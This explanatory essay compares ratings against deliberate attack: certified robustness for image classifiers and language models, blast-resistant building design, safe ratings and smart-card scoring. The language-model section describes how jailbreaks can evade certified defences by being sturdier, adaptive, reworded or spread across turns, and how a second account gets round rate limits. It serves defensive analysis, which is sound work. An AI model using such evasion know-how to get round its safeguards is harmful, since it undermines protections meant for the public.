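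Testing with random noise is still a useful check on a defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that attackers had already broken and found that none improved accuracy under noise. They had only made errors harder to find with the usual search.

### A radius that holds against every attack

A search that finds no error within some distance doesn't show that there is none. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to prove it for a modified classifier. Their method makes many noisy copies of a picture, asks an ordinary network to label each one, and returns the most common label. Suppose the network gives the leading label to a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies and the runner-up to a share $p_B$. Then no change shorter than

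$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. Researchers call $R$ the certified radius. With two labels it simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If the noise has a spread of 0.5 and 99 percent of copies get the leading label, the radius is 1.16.

The formula looks like Ford's with the sign reversed, but it applies to the majority vote. The underlying network may have errors much closer than 1.16, but they don't change the result unless they make up a majority of the votes.

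The proof works by imagining the worst possible network. When an attacker changes the picture, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. All we know is that the network gave 99 percent of the original cloud the right label. Which network, among all those that fit this fact, would lose the most votes from the shift? A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that it is one with a flat boundary directly across the attacker's path, so that all its wrong answers lie in the direction of the shift. Its share of right answers after a change of length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is

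$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, the worst-case network's vote share falls to 63 percent for a change of length 1 and to 50 percent at 1.16. Every other network keeps at least as many votes, so the attacker's skill, knowledge and search method make no difference within a radius of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because the worst-case network fails just outside this one.

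The guarantee takes a lot of computation because nobody can calculate a deep network's vote shares exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet and left each certificate with up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Even if every copy gets the same label, 100,000 copies can certify a radius of only about $4\sigma$. More noise extends the radius but makes the picture harder to recognize. At a radius of 0.5, the best classifier gave a correct, certified answer for 49 percent of pictures and classified 67 percent correctly when nobody attacked. At a radius of 3, those figures dropped to 12 and 44 percent.

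Everyday use is faster because a label without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, labeling a picture took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer for 12 percent of pictures. An attacker can make it decline more often by changing a picture so that the vote is nearly tied.

### Attackers who make large changes

A radius of 1 lets an attacker change one number in the picture by its full range, or 1,000 numbers by 8 steps out of 255 each. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue that real attackers have little reason to stay within such limits. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make a change that nobody could notice, and found no convincing case.

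People who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally have to get past software that recognises the broadcast. They can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers draw images from scratch, so there is no original picture to measure changes against. An attacker who wants to confuse a self-driving car could knock over a stop sign or put a bag on it, instead of altering it subtly as in the example researchers often use to motivate their work.

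Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but usually counts as a large change. Gilmer and colleagues tried large changes on a leading defence for handwritten-digit classifiers that nobody had broken under the rules it was designed for. The defence failed every time they altered only the background and left the digit readable. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked well, and the median attack needed six tries.

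Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which someone submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences increase errors on ordinary pictures, which makes this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with the others about how much weight these errors deserve. He points out that attackers also care whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. He would choose a classifier by estimating how often it will face an attacker. In his example, one defence lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and is worth using only if attackers of the expected kind are present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

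Cohen's proof still holds. A certified radius is a valid rating against a load the attacker chooses, and its threat model limits almost nothing except the length of the change. But it covers only one kind of load, as a sling's rating covers only weight, and the attacker can often use another kind.

### Certificates for images in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy has risen substantially since 2019. Much of the gain comes from using a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to clean each noisy copy before classification. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier to handle the diffusion model's worst errors. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures with a correct, certified label.

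| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The newer figures come from 100 pictures, so each could be off by about nine percentage points. Even so, over a third of pictures have no certificate at a radius of 1.

With a single noise level, a system still has to trade performance at small radii against performance at large ones. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let a second network choose the noise level for each picture. An attacker could then try to change the choice of noise instead of the label, so their system certifies both and reports the smaller radius. On ImageNet it certified 60.6 percent of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 17.0 percent at 2.0. At the same radii, a standard system certified 64.4 percent and none with low noise, and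 47.8 and 24.0 percent with high noise. On smaller pictures, their system took about 23 seconds to certify each one, compared with 14 for the standard method. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that treats the network as approximately linear around each picture and is nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing.

Another approach avoids sampling by limiting how quickly a network's score can change. If the score can never change by more than $K$ per unit of distance, no change to the picture smaller than $|f(x)|/K$ can flip the label. This is the linear classifier's formula with $K$ in place of $\lVert w \rVert$. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built such networks with one to two billion parameters. These certificates have no sampling error, but they cover fewer pictures, 22.4 percent of ImageNet at a radius of 1 and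 41.2 percent at about 0.14.

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. According to the review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in one widely studied certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified a digit classifier on 98.42 percent of test pictures at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded. One source of such errors is a common shortcut that underestimates $K$ and so overstates the radius. An attacker who knows about the flaw can target the program as the weakest component.

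Small improvements in certified accuracy also deserve some suspicion. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The variation in their certified robustness was larger than nearly all the gains reported in 11 earlier papers.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes less demanding certificates, which hold on average over many inputs rather than for each one. This may be a worthwhile tradeoff for ordinary use, but like the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, the certificates depend on nobody choosing inputs to cause a failure.

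### Certificates for language models

Language models take text, so researchers count changed characters or words instead of measuring a distance. SmoothLLM, an early certified defence, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its certificate, stated formally in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), gives the probability that the defence works, assuming a jailbreak fails once at least $k$ of its characters change.

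If the alterations have an 80 percent chance of disabling the jailbreak in each of five copies, the majority is safe 94 percent of the time. If an attacker finds a sturdier jailbreak, which the alterations disable only 40 percent of the time, that figure falls to 32 percent. Cohen's guarantee holds for any attack within the radius, but this one depends on how fragile the attack is, which the attacker controls. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the sharp cutoff this guarantee assumes is rare in practice. Attacks usually weaken gradually as more characters change, so the paper replaces the cutoff with a probability estimated from known attacks. This is more realistic, but a new kind of attack may not weaken at the same rate as the known ones.

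Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, offer a guarantee for language models that is closer to the one for images. Their system makes many copies of a prompt, randomly removes parts of each copy except the fixed instructions, and combines the responses. The guarantee covers every variant that differs from the original prompt in at most a set number of places. They also trained the model to understand incomplete prompts, which limits the loss of quality. On Llama-3, the success rate of one family of automated attacks fell from 84.2 to 1.2 percent, while the system kept 94.1 percent of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2 percent was measured in tests and is not guaranteed by the proof, and adaptive attacks have beaten other language-model defences that reported similarly low rates.

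Gilmer and colleagues' objection is even stronger for text. Someone who wants harmful help usually writes the whole prompt, and can change nearly every word of a request while keeping its meaning. The new prompt then lies far outside any radius around the old one. Work on longer exchanges has begun, including *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026), but in a conversation an attacker has even more room to vary the wording and can spread a request over several messages.

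## Buildings designed against bombs

Some of the rules that now protect buildings against bombs began with an accident. On 16 May 1968 leaking gas exploded in an 18th-floor flat at Ronan Point, a 22-storey block in east London whose walls were large concrete panels that also held up the floors. According to the public inquiry's findings, which a housing minister reported to Parliament (Hansard, 1968), the explosion blew out panels in an outer wall, other parts then failed in turn, and the whole south-east corner collapsed, above and below the flat.

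The inquiry called this "progressive collapse", in which a local failure spreads from one part of a building to the next. It blamed the design rather than the workmanship, although the local authority had certified that the block met the by-laws of the time. According to an account of the inquiry in *What went wrong and why*, from the trade magazine *Building*, most engineers who developed tall blocks of this kind had not considered the problem. A panel's factor of safety against weight or wind does not show what happens to the rest of the block once the panel is gone.

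The inquiry recommended enough steel at the joints to tie the panels together, and a layout that gives loads another route when something fails. The government expected to check up to 200 blocks.

### Three columns in Oklahoma City

On 19 April 1995 a truck bomb exploded on the street directly in front of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building (NIST, *Oklahoma City Bombing 1995*). The charge was equivalent to about 4,000 pounds of TNT, according to the *Mitigation Assessment Team Report* from FEMA, the US emergency management agency. The nine-storey office building had an ordinary reinforced-concrete frame that followed federal specifications (Corley and Sturm, 2001, *Forensic Engineering Lessons Learned Oklahoma City Bombing Part Two*).

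The north face of the Murrah Building had fewer columns at street level than higher up, so heavy beams at the third floor carried the columns that had nothing beneath them. The blast destroyed three street-level columns, and the beams fell, bringing down the floors and roof above. In the case study *Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building, Oklahoma City*, Lew estimates that the blast destroyed 4 percent of the floor area and that the collapse raised the loss to 42 percent. The collapse, rather than the blast, killed most of the 168 people who died, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Design of Buildings to Resist Progressive Collapse* (2009).

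The building therefore multiplied the bomb's effect by about ten. Engineers have since tried to prevent this by designing for a bomb of a stated size, keeping vehicles away, and making sure that a building can stay standing after losing a column.

### A charge at a distance

A designer who knows what kind of bomb to expect can make the walls, windows and columns strong enough to withstand it. The threat is a quantity of explosive at a given distance, and engineers combine the two numbers into a scaled distance:

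$$Z = \frac{R}{W^{1/3}}$$

Here $R$ is the distance and $W$ is the weight of the charge in TNT equivalent. In the open air, two explosions with the same $Z$ produce about the same peak pressure. Doubling the distance so allows eight times the charge for the same peak pressure, because the cube root of eight is two. For example, the peak pressure is about the same on a wall 50 feet from a 500-pound charge as on a wall 100 feet from a 4,000-pound charge.

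The larger explosion lasts about twice as long, though, so its total push is about twice as great. This matters for heavy walls and columns, which take time to move. A wall could survive the smaller explosion and fail in the larger one, even though the peak pressure is the same. Nearby buildings can also reflect the blast and make it worse than the open-air rule predicts.

This kind of rating is useful if the stated threat is realistic, but a bomber can bring a larger charge. The required distance grows only with the cube root of the charge, so a charge ten times as large requires about 2.2 times the distance. That is practical on a military base with empty land around it, but an office 20 feet from the kerb would need another 23 feet, which may mean closing the street.

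### Barriers and distance

Designers can also limit the load. Bollards, walls and heavy planters keep vehicles at a distance, known as standoff, and manufacturers rate them by crash test. In the most common American test for heavy barriers, under ASTM F2656, a laboratory drives a 15,000-pound truck into the barrier at 30, 40 or 50 miles an hour. It measures how far the front of the cargo bed gets past the barrier, because that is where a bomb would be. The best rating allows no more than one metre.

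Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a truck has about 2.8 times as much energy at 50 miles an hour as at 30. An attacker may have a heavier truck than the one in the test, but the designer can put bends in the approach road so that no truck can reach the rated speed. This gives the defender some control over the load, which makes the rating more credible than one that depends on a guess about the attacker's plans. AI developers try something similar when they limit how many requests an account can make, but an attacker can get around that limit much more easily, by opening a second account.

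Barriers can stop vehicles where there is room for them, but they don't stop a bomb that someone carries in by hand. Even a perfect barrier at the edge of a narrow pavement leaves a truck close to the building. The U.S. Department of Defense applies its rules for preventing collapse to buildings of three or more storeys, regardless of their standoff distance.

### Removing a column on paper

Those rules begin by assuming the damage has already happened. In the alternate path method, an engineer deletes a column or a section of load-bearing wall from a model of the building and checks whether the rest can bridge the gap. The engineer then restores it and repeats the check elsewhere. England was the first country to address progressive collapse explicitly in its building standards, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *UFC 4-023-03* (2005), an earlier edition of the American rules.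 Ronan Point prompted the change, and the IRA's bombing campaign later gave further reason for it.

The method spares engineers from guessing the size of the bomb. Once the column is gone, the remaining load is mostly the weight of the building and its contents, which an attacker doesn't choose and engineers know how to design for.

Lew's case study includes a calculation of this kind for the Murrah Building. Engineers first worked out which parts the same bomb would destroy in several strengthened versions of the building, and removed those parts from the model. They then loaded the remaining structure with its own weight plus a quarter of the usual allowance for people and furniture. They assumed that falling material would strike with twice its resting force, which brings back a safety factor of two, though against gravity rather than the bomber. A part would survive if it had more than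 twice the strength needed to hold the resting load, and fail if it had less than the strength needed. Anything in between needed a closer look.

| Version of the building | Estimated cost of strengthening | Floor area lost |
|---|---|---|
| As built | – | 42% |
| Thick concrete walls with window openings on the north face | $2.37 million | 4% |
| Heavier columns and beams on the north face | $3.64 million | 4% |
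| Interior walls, original position | $1.95 million | 34% |
| Interior walls, alternative position | $2.30 million | 31% |

The engineers designed all four schemes to resist earthquakes, without specifically considering bombs. The two schemes on the north face eliminated the progressive collapse, while the interior walls helped only modestly. Strengthening a building against earthquakes therefore gave some protection against a bomb, but how much depended heavily on where the strengthening was placed. An owner who compared only earthquake protection could have chosen the cheapest interior scheme to save $420,000, but the building would then have lost about eight times as much floor area to this bomb.

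Column removal has its own limit, because the engineer still has to decide how much to remove. In the standard American check, the engineer removes one column or section of wall at a time, but the Oklahoma City bomb destroyed three columns. A building that passes could still collapse if a larger bomb, or a second one, destroys more than the engineer removed. The U.S. Department of Defense acknowledges that it is usually impractical to design an ordinary building to survive severe loads over a large part of its structure.

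The department therefore combines column removal with two other measures. The first ties the floors and walls together so that they can pass load from damaged areas to undamaged ones. The second strengthens the outer columns and walls so that a bomb destroys fewer of them. For buildings in the second of the department's four risk categories, designers can use either column removal or both of the other measures. The highest category requires all three. If someone has identified a specific bomb threat, designers must also strengthen the building against it, but doing so doesn't exempt them from the collapse rules.

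An AI developer could likewise assume that a jailbreak has got past one safeguard and test how much harm the others prevent. As with columns, the result would depend on how many safeguards the tester removed. It would also be misleading if the same jailbreak could defeat several safeguards at once.

### Whether an attack has a probability

None of these methods settles which buildings deserve the money. The U.S. Department of Defense concludes that there have been too few progressive collapses to estimate the probability of any particular cause, so its rules depend mainly on how many people a collapse could kill. Other US agencies have ranked possible targets with a formula:

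$$\text{risk} = \text{threat} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{consequence}$$

The risk of an attack can be estimated by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised this approach, including a version that the Department of Homeland Security used, in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008).

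The formula can rank sites wrongly because its terms can depend on each other. Suppose guards protect one site half the time, and an attack there succeeds 80 percent of the time when they are away and never when they are present. The site's average vulnerability is 40 percent. A second site has a constant vulnerability of 60 percent. If the threat and consequence are the same at both sites, the formula ranks the second as riskier. But an attacker who waits for the guards to leave succeeds 80 percent of the time at the first site, so the first is actually riskier.

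Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended the formula in 2010 as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that the probability of an attack, like that of an engineering failure, depends on what we currently know. Brown and Cox disagree in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), because an attacker can read the defender's assessment and respond to it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who expects strong defences against the top two, and doubts that the bottom two would work, chooses the middle one. The attacks that the experts ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. A different attacker might copy the top choice from the list, in which case a random ranking would be just as accurate as the experts'.

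Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, as Brown and Cox show with an attacker who has two plans. Plan A has a 30 percent chance of success, plan B has a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can afford to cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. The attacker should choose B, so under the standard analysis the defender spends the whole budget on defending against B.

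But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40 percent chance that it won't, and the attacker then switches to A. The expected number of deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures, depends on whether the attacker can do this research:

| Defence | Attacker can't research B | Attacker can research B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Budget split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

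Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the best worst case when the defender doesn't know what the attacker can learn. Here that means splitting the budget, which results in an extra 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker can't do the research.

They also suggest that better information for attackers can reduce the risk, because an attacker who can research both plans will sometimes call off the attack. This seems wrong on their own numbers. Better information prevents only attacks that would have failed, and the fully informed attacker succeeds 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for one who can't do any research.

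Ezell and Collins, one of his co-authors, replied in a letter. Brown and Cox quote parts of it in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011). Ezell and Collins object that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the proposed methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answer that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

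They are right on both points, but the second doesn't fully answer Ezell. A counterexample shows that the formula can give the wrong ranking, but not how often it does so in practice or whether another method would do better across thousands of real sites. Cox, as quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, prefers that the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then choose a defence accordingly. That requires knowing what the attacker wants and can do, which is much of the information that was missing before.

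Another approach is to calculate how many attacks security spending would have to stop to be worth its cost. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* does this for the extra US spending since 2001 and arrives at 1,667 attacks a year that would otherwise have succeeded, or between four and five a day. Readers can judge whether that is plausible without a precise forecast of what terrorists will do. The paper also criticises officials for concentrating on worst cases, which is a reasonable objection to Brown and Cox's rule if people apply the rule without regard to cost.

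The cost grows quickly because the defender doesn't know which building a bomber will choose. Strengthening 1,000 similar buildings would cost about $2.4 billion at the price of the cheaper north-face scheme for the Murrah Building. Strengthening only half of them would leave a bomber the other half to choose from. In 2024, to match its general antiterrorism standard, the U.S. Department of Defense stopped requiring its existing buildings to meet the collapse rules, but kept the rules mandatory for new buildings of three or more storeys.

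## Safes and smart cards rated by the attacker's time, tools and skill

Safe testers try to break into a sample, and the rating records which tools they used and how long the safe kept them out. The load is the effort of an attacker who wants the safe to fail. Nobody can predict which safe a burglar will choose, or which building a bomber will choose, and the rating doesn't depend on predicting this.

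### Minutes against a set of tools

The American standard for burglary-resistant safes is UL 687, from Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation that began in the 1890s with electrical equipment. In the name of a rating, TL stands for tools, TR for cutting torches, and the number is the time in minutes. UL (2009) lists ten classes, the hardest of which involves an hour of tools, torches and explosives. Three of the more common ones look like this:

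| Rating | What the testers may use | Minutes | Where they may attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Hand tools, lockpicks, drills, grinding points, pressure devices | 15 | Door and front face |
| TL-30 | The same, plus cutting wheels and power saws | 30 | Door and front face |
| TRTL-30x6 | Tools and cutting torches | 30 | All six sides |

Two people carry out every TL test, according to the retailer American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*. They succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through it, according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*. The clock measures "net working time", which Safe and Vault Store defines as the time when a tool is touching the safe. Dean Safe, another retailer, notes that the clock stops while the testers replace a broken drill bit. A real burglary takes longer than the rated time because burglars also have to change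 tools and stop to listen for footsteps.

A burglar who can reach the back of a TL-15 safe can apply a load that the rating doesn't cover. The x6 classes cover attacks on all six sides. A TL-15 safe must also weigh at least 750 pounds or come with instructions for anchoring it, which makes it harder for a burglar to carry off and attack elsewhere.

The European standard, *EN 1143-1* (2019), combines time and tools into a single score, measured in resistance units. Each minute counts for more with a more powerful tool, so a safe that resists a heavy cutting machine for ten minutes gets more units than one that resists a crowbar for the same time. The standard calls for technical documentation as well as a sample, so that testers can study the design and plan where to attack. BSI's *BS EN 1143-1*, the British edition, sets separate minimum scores for partial access, such as a hole big enough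 for a hand, and for complete access. The results are converted into grades, from 0 to VI for safes and up to XIII for vaults, which insurers use to decide how much to cover (Chubbsafes' *Test Procedures*).

Before attack tests became the norm, German standards of the 1960s to 1980s specified how manufacturers had to build safes. This made safes quick to develop. But according to ESSA, the European trade association for security products, burglars knew the basic design, and once they had learned to open one manufacturer's product, they could open the others in a similar way.

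*LPS 1175* (2024), a British standard for doors, fences and enclosures, rates tools and time separately. A letter from A to H indicates the toolkit and the number of attackers, and a number gives the minimum delay of 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes. Kit A contains small items such as a knife, a glass cutter and fishing line. Until 2019 the standard had a single scale that raised tools and minutes together. A buyer who wanted five minutes of delay also had to pay for resistance to toolkit C, according to Security Magazine's *The Thinking Behind Recent Changes in LPS 1175*. Now a jeweller who fears a quick smash-and-grab by people with heavy tools can ask for D3, which means at least three minutes of delay against kit D.

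This is about as close as any product comes to a rating an attacker can't simply sidestep. It states a threat model (which tools and how many people) and gives a measured result, but it can go out of date. Hilson argues in *Security Perimeters* that because of lithium-ion batteries, criminals can now buy professional cutting tools for under £200, while the toolkits in the standard reflect older threats. A door rated D5 resists kit D for as long as it did before, but more burglars now carry something stronger, and the rating doesn't show this.

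### Why minutes need an alarm

Fifteen minutes of resistance is useless if the burglar has all weekend. Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, turned this into a rule for computer networks, borrowing from physical security. If $P$ is the time that the protection holds, $D$ the time it takes to detect the attack and $R$ the time it takes to respond, then the defence works when

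$$P > D + R$$

In Schwartau's example, robbers smash the window of a jewellery store. The alarm goes off after one second. The police take 20 seconds to analyse the call, 20 to send a car and between one and four minutes to drive there. The robbers assume a total response time of two minutes, which gives them 121 seconds including the second before the alarm. The glass gives almost no protection, so they can take whatever they can carry in that time.

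Suppose the owner locks the jewels in a TL-15 safe, which provides 900 seconds of protection. That is well above both 121 seconds and the 281 seconds the police need if the drive takes four minutes. But if the robbers cut the alarm line at night and the owner discovers the theft eight hours later, $D$ is 28,800 seconds, and the same safe provides about a thirtieth of the time required.

An attacker can also choose a moment when the response is slow. In February 2014 a co-pilot hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight and landed it in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning. No Swiss fighter escorted the plane, because the Swiss Air Force didn't fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays. The co-pilot may not have chosen the time for that reason, but an attacker who knew the air force's hours could have.

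The alarm's location matters too. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook, starts the timeline when the defenders first detect the intruder, so it doesn't count the delay from barriers the intruder has already passed. Suppose someone needs 4 minutes to get through a wall, 2 to cross the building and 15 to open a vault, and the guards take 18 minutes to arrive. If the sensor is on the vault door, the guards arrive three minutes too late. Moving it to the fence outside means the intruder still has 21 minutes of work left when the alarm sounds, so the guards arrive in time.

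Delays from separate barriers add up, as IFSEC Global notes of LPS 1175 products. This claim is more modest than one that multiplies the failure rates of layers, and it holds up better against a clever attacker because cutting through one door doesn't open the next. It fails if the burglar has a tool above the class of every door, because then none of the ratings apply.

Time-based protection makes sense for an AI developer when somebody monitors use and can close an account before the attacker gets what they want. It doesn't help against a person running a downloaded model on their own computer, where nobody is monitoring. If the model gives harmful instructions in a single reply, closing the account comes too late even if detection is instant.

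### Scoring an attack on a smart card

A smart card, such as a bank card, has a chip that stores secret keys. The attacker may be a thief or the cardholder, and can work on the card at home for months without guards interrupting. Certifiers therefore estimate the attacker's total effort in points, instead of measuring the delay in minutes.

They do this under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which an accredited laboratory attacks a product and a certification body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), approves the result. The general scheme scores an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment it requires. For chips, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), guidance from European certifiers, replaces the window of opportunity with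 the number of sample cards an attacker needs. It also gives each factor two scores, one for finding the attack and one for repeating it on another card.

An invented attack shows how the table would apply. An expert buys 20 cards and gets hold of a design document that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement. After three months with €50,000 of measuring equipment, the expert can extract a card's key and writes down the procedure. A competent technician with the same equipment can then extract the key from a stolen card in an afternoon.

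| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over one month | 5 | Under a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted | 2 | Public | 0 |
| Sample cards | 10 to 29 | 1 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| **Total** | | **16** | | **9** |

The sum is 25, which falls in the "moderate" band of 25 to 30. A score up to 15 earns no rating, 16 to 20 is "basic", 21 to 24 is "enhanced-basic", and 31 or more is "high". If this is the easiest attack on the card, the card resists attackers of moderate potential. It would fail an evaluation at the highest level, AVA_VAN.5, where every practical attack must score at least 31.

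The guidance classes tools costing up to €10,000 as standard and those costing up to €200,000 as specialised. If the price of the expert's equipment fell to €9,000, the attack would lose four points and the card would drop to enhanced-basic. According to Joint Interpretation Library, the tables will need revising as computing power grows and tools become cheaper.

Points can also come from secrecy. In an example from Thiebeauld (2015), an attack that extracts an encryption key from a chip scores 26. Six of those points come from the attacker's need for critical design information. If that information leaked, the score would fall to 20 and the chip's rating would drop two bands, from moderate to basic, without any change to the hardware.

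The scores are a negotiated scale rather than a physical measurement. A group of industry experts drew up the table. The developer can challenge the laboratory's scoring, and the certification body decides if they can't agree. Nobody has shown that a point for expertise represents as much difficulty for an attacker as a point for time, so dividing 31 by an attacker's expected score wouldn't give a meaningful factor of safety. A buyer can still use the scores to tell which of two cards is harder to break, provided the laboratory has found the easiest attack on each.

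Unlike a criminal, the laboratory can see design documents and may get "open samples", special versions of the chip that run test software. The evaluator uses these to save time, then adds points for how hard they would be for an outsider to obtain. Testing a new chip at the top level takes about three person-months, and the evaluator estimates how long a real attacker would need.

How quickly the defender responds can also matter. If each card has its own key and the bank deactivates a card within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week is useless, and the guidance treats it as "not practical". But if the card contains a key that the whole system shares, an attack that takes a year can still be worthwhile.

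### Finding an attack and repeating it

Smart-card certifiers separate the discovery of an attack from its repetition, unlike the general Common Criteria method, because they want to know what happens after someone publishes a script on the internet. They assume that the discoverer gives complete instructions to a different person. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, as the Joint Interpretation Library acknowledges that rival criminal gangs may keep a profitable technique to themselves.

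Time scores higher in the repeating column than in the finding column. A few hours' work earns one point for finding an attack and three for repeating it. That seems right, because a criminal has to find the attack only once but has to repeat it for every card. If the discoverer extracts a master key that all the cards share, the repeating column gets no points.

But the certifiers then add the two columns, reasoning that both phases together make up the complete attack. The total hides how much of the difficulty lies in finding the attack and how much in repeating it. The invented attack, with 16 points for finding and 9 for repeating, totals 25, and so does one that scores 23 and 2. For a bank with a million cards, the second is much more dangerous, because once someone finds it, people with little skill can repeat it on every card. A published rating would be more useful if it gave both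 scores.

Under the same guidance, repeating a jailbreak that someone has posted online would score 2 points, because it takes less than an hour on an ordinary computer and requires no skill or secret knowledge. All the resistance would have to come from the difficulty of discovering the jailbreak in the first place.

A card's score can also drop when an attack method becomes routine. Once a certification body decides that the method is "mature", the time and expertise spent inventing it no longer count toward the score. In the hypothetical example, that could remove up to 10 of the 25 points and leave the card with no rating.

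GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, compared the smart-card table with the general one to see how they would suit connected devices such as household gadgets. Its working group considers remote attacks much more important than physical ones for these devices, and calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic". But manufacturers often patch connected devices regularly, while many smart cards can't easily be updated.

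### When nobody can calculate the work

Security engineers had noticed the difficulty with such estimates decades earlier. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described the work factor, a principle from physical security: compare the cost of getting past a mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has $26^4$, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone who types one every five seconds needs up to 26 days to try them all, while a computer that tests a million a second needs less than half a second. Anyone who gives a figure for the work factor therefore has to state how the attacker can make the attempts.

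Cryptographers still count work this way, in "bits of security". But Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the work factor applies only imperfectly to computers, because many protection mechanisms don't allow such a calculation. Systematic trial may never defeat these mechanisms, so an attacker waits for a hardware fault or looks for a mistake in the implementation, and it is very hard to estimate how long that will take.

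They had the same reservation about relying on detection. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet can be good enough, because a thief has to damage the cabinet, which the owner will notice. A computer intruder usually leaves no physical damage and may erase the records, which makes $D$ in Schwartau's rule very uncertain. Schwartau still wanted networks to depend more on fast detection and response, because he considered the networks' protection time "unmeasurable".

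Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers not to rely on keeping a design secret. The smart-card table goes against that advice by giving points for confidential documents. The points are a reasonable estimate of the effort an attack takes now, since secrets take effort to steal, but they can suddenly stop being valid if the documents leak.

### Two flaws in certified chips

The German chip maker Infineon has supplied chips for identity cards, computers and security tokens, many of them certified under the Common Criteria. In 2017 researchers announced ROCA, a flaw in how some of these chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used form of encryption. An RSA key pair is made from two large secret primes. To find primes quickly, Infineon's software chose ones with a particular structure, and an attacker who knew that structure could work out the private key from the public one. Devices certified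 to Common Criteria level EAL 5+ had contained the flaw since at least 2012, according to the discoverers' page, CRoCS's *ROCA*.

Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* gives the researchers' estimates that breaking a flawed 1024-bit key would take less than 45 days on one processor, on average, and a flawed 2048-bit key about 50 years, or a month on 600 processors. A correctly generated 2048-bit key would take far longer. SecurityWeek reported that other researchers soon showed the attack could be faster than first thought. On 3 November 2017 Estonia blocked its affected identity cards and began issuing new certificates. Officials had found no sign of identity theft, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

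The attacker needed no card, only a public key, which people share freely. The smart-card table doesn't reflect this advantage, because it gives an attack zero points for samples whether it requires nine cards or none. But the attacker had to repeat the full computation for every new 2048-bit key. Breaking a thousand keys would have taken about 50,000 processor-years, so the flaw was a serious threat to selected people but a much smaller one to everybody at once.

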